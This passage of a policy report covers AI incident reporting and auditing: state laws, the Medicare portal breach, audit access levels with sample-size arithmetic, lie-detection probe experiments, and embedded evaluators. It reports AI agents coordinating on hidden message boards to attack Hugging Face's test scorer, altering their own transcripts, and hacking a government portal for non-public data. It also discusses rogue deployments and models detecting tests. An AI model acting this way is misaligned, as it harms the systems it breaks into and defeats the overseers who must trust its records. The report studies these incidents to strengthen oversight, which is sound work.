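| Who gets the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company establishes it, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
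| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months |
| What the governor and legislature get | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |

A California incident report has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include logs or reasoning traces. The public can't request the reports under the state's public records law. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use.

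New York's office can ask for more by writing regulations that add reporting requirements, including information gathered after an incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

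### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't count

SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

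1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changes or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
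4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider one of its conditions arguably met, because the breach happened during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI had not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the deception condition, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

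METR's finding that agents had altered some of their transcripts, which came out in late August after the hearing, strengthens the case that there was deception. But it would not necessarily have changed the state's answer, because the last condition is the hardest to meet, and stealing test answers is far from killing 50 people.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the rule is circular. A company has to know whether an incident shows a higher catastrophic risk before it must report it, but reports are largely meant to help find that out. They propose requiring brief reports on many more kinds of events, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. The office could then ask for details where they matter. This seems better than the current definition, though it would bring in many minor reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency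 Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

A wider definition would not be enough on its own. If OpenAI had filed a report, the state could have received only a date and a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list what it would still have needed to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. The answers are in logs, prompts and traces, and SB 53's reporting rules don't let the office demand them. Arnold and Llerena therefore also want regulators to have investigative powers.

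*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the basic approach of SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. But it also argues that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a tougher version in August. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack.

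New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours wouldn't have helped. Arnold and Llerena found that the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a company wouldn't have to report this event under either one.

### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

The federal government has more influence over AI companies but has disclosed little about how it uses that influence. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*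 (2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not release information about the framework. Companies may have good reason to keep their test results private, but that is not a reason to withhold the rules of the tests. Without the rules, outsiders can't easily judge which records the testers see or whether they treat companies equally.

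Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which was law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
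- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators inside a company could avoid the circularity in SB 53, because they might see a suspicious transcript before anyone had decided whether it was an incident. They would also see much that is unrelated to incidents, so the terms of their access would matter more than the terms of a written report.

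### The Medicare portal

Australia found out in 2026 how long a government can wait when it depends on a company to tell it about a breach. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Documents released to parliament in November allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct what happened:

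| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacks the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. |
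| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours later. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have now heard about it. |

The agency therefore waited 83 days for notice. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, but it knew for at least the last 29. The government then took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

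These delays need different remedies. A reporting deadline could shorten the 29-day delay. Had they applied, California's 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, and New York's 72-hour limit by mid-August. But neither state's definition would clearly have covered this breach, which caused no known injury. A deadline also wouldn't shorten the first 54 days, because it starts only when the company discovers the breach. Shortening that period would require better monitoring. Companies also need to keep records, because if OpenAI had deleted its records of agent runs after 30 days, its review might have found nothing. The nine-day delay was on the government's side, and a staffed contact point for AI companies would probably have prevented most of it.

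The email also shows how much a government may have to take on trust. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or credentials, and offered to provide supporting evidence. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage". Services Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI would have the fullest record of what the agent tried to do and why.

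*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice. It also reports that three other government systems may have been affected. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

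### The case against giving governments more

One objection is that regulators don't have the staff to understand what they receive. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before its law takes effect, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November. In the EU, national authorities can borrow experts from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. They have to justify each request, and the AI Office judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025).

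Borrowing experts works well for an occasional difficult case but not for a steady flow of reports. The shortage of experts also matters more for some questions than others. The supervisor investigating surnames needs a statistician and enough test applications, and many financial supervisors already employ statisticians. But very few public bodies could work out why an agent escaped its test environment.

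Leaks are a more serious worry. A regulator that collected traces from several developers would hold material that competitors and foreign governments want, and the Medicare breach showed that government servers are not always secure. Authorities can reduce the risk by inspecting records on the company's systems instead of taking copies, and Article 74 already allows remote access to documentation and datasets where appropriate.

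Secrecy can also keep warnings from agencies that could use them. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on sharing in some state laws and point out that national security is mainly a federal matter. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would be safer than email, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. It makes sense to share a description of the danger widely but limit the underlying logs to very few recipients.

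Governments could also misuse their powers for political ends. An administration that can delay a model's release could favour companies that support it, or demand records from one that has criticised it. The usual safeguard is to make the authority give reasons for each demand, so that the company can challenge it in court. But a company that needs the same officials to approve its next model may not sue. Publishing the number of demands each company receives, and the legal basis for them, would make unequal treatment easier to spot without revealing trade secrets.

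The strongest objection to letting regulators demand logs is that the state could read the conversations of people who have done nothing to attract a regulator's attention. Many users tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics. SB 53 largely avoids this danger because its reports contain so little. The European powers over high-risk systems give authorities more access to people's records, and the main protection is that authorities may request only what is strictly necessary.

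That rule gives limited protection. The supervisor may well need thousands of files to detect a difference between surnames, so a necessary request can still expose many people. The confidentiality duty also does not override duties to provide information under national criminal law. An applicant whose bank statement contained signs of tax evasion could not be sure that the supervisor would keep it confidential.

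Courts may not protect people's privacy. A judge ordered OpenAI to give newspaper publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations over the company's objections. The supervisor can protect people better by requesting less data. It could choose a random sample of applications itself, so that the lender can't pick the flattering ones, and have the lender replace names such as M. Keller's with codes before sending them. The supervisor would need a way to check the codes against the originals in a few cases. Someone should also be able to object on Keller's behalf, because the lender's lawyers will be defending the lender and Keller won't know about the request.

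## How much access an outside auditor needs

A supervisor can order the lender to open its files, but an outside auditor gets only the access that the lender or developer grants or the law requires. Companies have an interest in granting little. In 2021, when the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Whether that is true depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

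### Four kinds of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the system instead of the system itself:

| Access | What the auditor gets | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees the outputs | Submits test applications and reads the recommendations |
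| Grey-box | Also sees some internals, such as token probabilities | Sees how likely the model was to write "refuse" |
| White-box | Sees all the internals and can retrain the model | Checks what the model retains about an applicant's surname |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Reads the screener's code and the lender's own tests |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access with or without any other kind of access. Auditors can also do white-box analysis through structured access, an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box".

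Logs, traces and scores fit these categories awkwardly. Logs of past decisions are closest to outside-the-box access, because they describe how the lender has used the system. They show what happened to real applicants, whereas a test query shows how the system would treat a new one. A stated confidence score is part of the output, so black-box access covers it. Charnock and colleagues class token probabilities as grey-box but raw reasoning traces as black-box, although ordinary customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can't see raw traces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both traces and token scores in a level of audit it calls black-box. Someone who reads that a company passed a "black-box audit" therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw any reasoning traces.

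### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of an AI system's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. If the screener approved every application with a certain phrase in a payment reference, thousands of ordinary test applications might never reveal it.

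Queries also don't show which part of a system caused a fault. An auditor could find that the screener ignores a flatmate's transfers, but not whether the screener's code dropped them or the model misread them. A company that knows the tests in advance can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the fault.

With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, instead of trying changes at random. They can also retrain the model on a few examples to find out whether safety training suppressed a dangerous ability without removing it. Outside-the-box access helps them find other problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

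A model's internals may even provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries can't easily do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't. The same test could work for surnames, but a model that has just read a name probably still represents it somewhere, and finding it there wouldn't prove that the name affected the recommendation.

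Most of the evidence for the argument concerns hidden flaws and dangerous abilities, and the argument is strongest there. It is weaker for questions about outcomes, such as how often the lender refuses each group. Casper and colleagues also accept that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They add that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if the company runs the auditor's queries through the system that real applicants face and reports the answers honestly. The two papers are compatible on the main point, since black-box access can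 be necessary without being enough, and Cen and Alur themselves ask when an auditor needs more.

### Grading access and confidence

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to work out the least access researchers need. They reviewed published safety research, interviewed AI researchers, and sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information about it. Sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, but researchers doubted it would be for future models. Some had dropped projects because they couldn't get access to suitable models.

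Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a special interface for trusted researchers. It would include stable versions of each model that stay available after a successor comes out. Ordinary audits need this too, because if the developer updates the model halfway through a six-week audit of the screener, the auditor's results will mix two different systems.

Charnock and colleagues (2026) propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. They intend these to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access and substantial information would suit a large jump in ability. White-box access and comprehensive information would suit the biggest advances, or cases where the decision to release a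 model depends on the result.

Brundage and colleagues start from how confident the audit's readers can be. Their four AI Assurance Levels are meant for companies that build the most advanced models, and the costs are very rough estimates:

| Level | Access and time | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with traces and token scores; weeks to a few months | "We found no evidence in three weeks that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
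| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews; months | "We repeated some of the company's tests, and it followed its release rules" | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | White-box access, detailed logs, authority to examine anything; years | "The company has no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
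| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams; continuous | "The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended the first as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

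The levels show how far the auditor had to trust the company. At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can be accurate for the part examined but wrong for the company as a whole. An audit of the lender's screener 3.2 may provide little information about version 3.3, or about a different screener the lender uses for credit cards.

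Deeper access does not always give a better answer, though ranking access levels on a single scale can suggest that it does. An auditor who could inspect every number in the model, but had only 50 application files from each group, would still have a poor estimate of the gap in approval rates.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the auditor wants to compare approval rates for applicants with German and Turkish surnames. The auditor draws *n* applications at random from each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

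$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Solving for *n* gives the number of cases needed per group:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{E^2}$$

When both approval rates are near 50%, the term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 770 files per group. With 50 files per group, the margin would be about 20 points.

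Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,800 per group, assuming a 50% approval rate, which requires the most cases. If the lender approved about 90% of both groups, roughly 280 cases from each would give the 5-point margin.

A sample with a 5-point margin of error is too small to detect a 5-point gap reliably. If the true gap were 5 points, an auditor with 770 cases per group would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. To find one 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 1,570 cases per group. An auditor who reports "no significant gap" from a few hundred files may have had too few to detect one.

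The formula also assumes that the auditor picks the cases at random. If the lender picks them, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. If only 4% of applicants have Turkish surnames, the auditor would have to draw about 19,000 applications from the whole pool to get 770 of them. Sampling each group separately is much easier, but the auditor then needs the names or a reliable code for them.

If the auditor can run the screener, a paired test needs fewer cases. The auditor submits each test application twice, changing only the surname. Most pairs will get the same recommendation, which greatly reduces random variation. If the two recommendations differed in 10% of pairs and the gap was 5 points, about 150 pairs would give the same 5-point margin.

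However, this test measures only the effect of the surname itself. It would not show, for example, that the lender's rules on cash payments exclude more applicants from one group. It would reveal unequal treatment of flatmates' transfers only if the test applications included such transfers.

### An experiment with access, data and computing power

The calculation assumes that only the number of cases matters. Goyal and colleagues varied that number together with access to the model and the auditor's computing power, to find out whether more of one could make up for less of another.

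The experiments used a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit, in place of a human auditor. They varied the number of queries, the amount of access, and the probe's size, which represented computing power. Access ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Each combination was run 64 times. The experiments also covered different auditing tasks, and the most useful resource depended on the task.

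The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, some of which treated two groups very differently, and used the probe to estimate the fairness gap in each. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while more access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

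This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs the auditor can already see. The benefit of a larger probe may not carry over to ordinary audits, though, because the probe had to learn to estimate a gap, while an auditor who subtracts one approval rate from another needs hardly any computing power.

**Detecting faked responses.** In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query, runs a different one, and returns the answer to the second. For example, a lender could receive a test application with a Turkish surname and run it with a German one. The auditor's paired test would then find no gap.

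The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and made the fakes hard to spot by taking each one from a similar input that received the opposite answer with about the same strength. They measured detection by AUROC (another name for the AUC used to judge confidence scores), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the probe had access only to the predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. A bare "approve" or "refuse" doesn't reveal which application produced it. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains details that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

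Full access therefore gave an average of only about 0.7, although this includes probes that had just one query per classifier to learn from. Detection also depended on the developer's skill. When the fakes were cruder and didn't match the strength of the real answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

**Detecting lies.** The last task used four open-weight language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model had said whether simple statements were true, sometimes after an instruction to deceive. Told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city, for example, Llama replied that it was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe:

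| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the sampled hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. More data made up for much of the missing access, but not all. The deeper layers added very little on average. But full access helped far more with Mistral than with Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text, so a rule that sets the right amount of access for one model could be wrong for another.

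The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. Even with full access and all the training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes were learning to recognise an instruction to lie more than lying itself. An auditor should therefore be very cautious about using these probes to decide whether the screener's reasoning trace gives its real reason for refusing a loan.

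The experiment has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, took five numbers as input and used artificial data, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a commercial screener. The fairness task went up to only 100 queries, far below the 770 cases per group in the calculation above. The researchers also knew which responses were fakes and lies, and used those labels to train the probes, whereas a real auditor may have no labelled examples. Better methods might achieve more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues suggest deployment logs as an extension but did not test them, so the experiment doesn't show how far logs could replace access to internals.

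### Matching access to the question

The clearest lesson is that an auditor should first specify what they want to know and then ask for the access it requires. For the lender, that might look like this:

| Question | What the auditor needs | What would add little |
|---|---|---|
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Outcomes and group labels for hundreds of randomly chosen cases per group | The model's internals |
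| Does the surname itself change the recommendation? | Permission to submit paired test applications | The source code, at first |
| Did the lender answer the tests honestly? | Internals, or independent records of what the system ran | More answers of the same kind |
| Did an officer review every refusal? | Complete logs from the staff login system | Any access to the model |
| Why did the system ignore the flatmate's transfers? | The screener's code, the text it sent to the model, and the trace | Approval rates |

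Paired tests are reliable only if the system treats test applications the same way as real ones. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the tests and behaved differently. An auditor could look for a similar trick by inspecting the inside of the model, but the lender can't grant that access alone because the model runs on the developer's servers. The auditor could instead submit some test applications through the normal website, without telling the lender which ones they are. If the answers differ from those in the official test, the auditor has a reason to ask for more access. This would need legal permission, since the applications would be fictitious.

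An auditor who is refused one resource can negotiate for others that partly replace it. A developer that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries, a stable version and free computing time. These may well be more useful than the internals for a fairness audit, but they would be a poor substitute for detecting faked answers, because in the experiment no number of bare predictions helped. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, so that readers can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

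The exchange also changes who bears the risk. Access to internals mainly puts the developer's trade secrets at risk, while access to more real cases exposes more applicants and more people like Keller, who appear in applicants' bank statements. The lender and the developer may readily agree to protect the model and open another thousand files, since the privacy risk falls on other people. Fictitious test applications avoid much of this problem, so the auditor should use them wherever the question allows and request real files only for questions about what happened to real people.

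## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

An auditor can send test applications through the lender's website, but needs a developer's permission to examine a model that the developer runs only inside its own company. Developers often use such models long before releasing them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on one.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model is too late. Apollo points out that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo thinks tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident,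 which originated much earlier in development.

### Four companies and a silent exit

The evaluator METR tried a broader approach in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May. They also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the company approved which confidential facts it could release, wrote one public report.

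The report's main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the pilot at any time before approving its information for release, and METR would not mention that it had taken part. The report names four companies, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left because it disliked its private report. Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential facts. METR noted this only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so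 some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR says openly that it depends on good relations with the companies. This is partly why it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those comparisons would have been especially useful to the lender, which has to choose a developer.

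### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation asked narrower questions and had much better records. On 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research could investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on 26 August. The agreement covered seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked for:

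1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

A regulator would probably also have asked whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The agreement excluded these questions. OpenAI also limited the assessment to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

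METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed more at learning how the test's automated scorer worked than at stealing the answers. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

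The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts in total, all with raw reasoning.

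The additional visits changed the findings substantially. For example, the researchers had assumed that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. An assessor who had left after the first two days would have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

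METR also tested whether its records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because of gaps within the transcripts, it could read only a little over 90%. An auditor could check the lender's log similarly by taking 100 refusal letters at random and looking for the matching entries.

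OpenAI still controlled what the outside researchers could see. They could not search its systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had made that model unavailable to its own researchers too. METR praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the team in some depth.

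### AI agents as readers

The three researchers had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves, because they did not have time to read every transcript in full. If they had worked eight hours a day for six days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and many were millions of tokens long, more text than several long novels.

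METR reports serious problems with using AI agents for this work. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and METR's agent did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second AI reviewer commented that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other attacking agents had approved it.

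Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts was also awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on it. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. The researchers had little alternative because they did not have time to read so much material themselves. Their count of the messages is fairly reliable because it depends little on an AI agent's judgement. Their accounts of why particular agents joined in are less reliable, because the researchers could not verify some of them by reading the transcripts closely.

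Readers could check only a small part of this evidence. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from reasoning traces, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Where METR was unsure what the original meant, the paraphrase includes its guess, which outsiders can't improve on without the original words.

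OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that it had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but METR stands by its conclusions.

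### From short visits to embedded staff

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models, with embedded assessors as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI published principles for the assessors' work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

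Altman was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A METR team worked at Anthropic between August and October. But the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come partly from announcements by two of them: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for the other assessors.

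| Assessor | What it examines | People and time | What it can see | Its report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff; 11 weeks | Performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, staff surveys; about 15 interviews | Public, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
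| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people; four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Continuing collaboration | The model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
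| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two assessments planned | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Public, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw traces, selected tests, many transcripts | Public, but OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

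The term "embedded assessor" doesn't indicate how independent the work is, because the projects differ too much. Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes the most complete procedure for disputes. It takes a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so someone outside OpenAI's management can compare it with the public version. But the committee can't give the public what OpenAI removed, and it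 is part of OpenAI's governance.

Transluce's agreement also forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. This is a serious restriction because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face's customers.

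### What Anthropic removed

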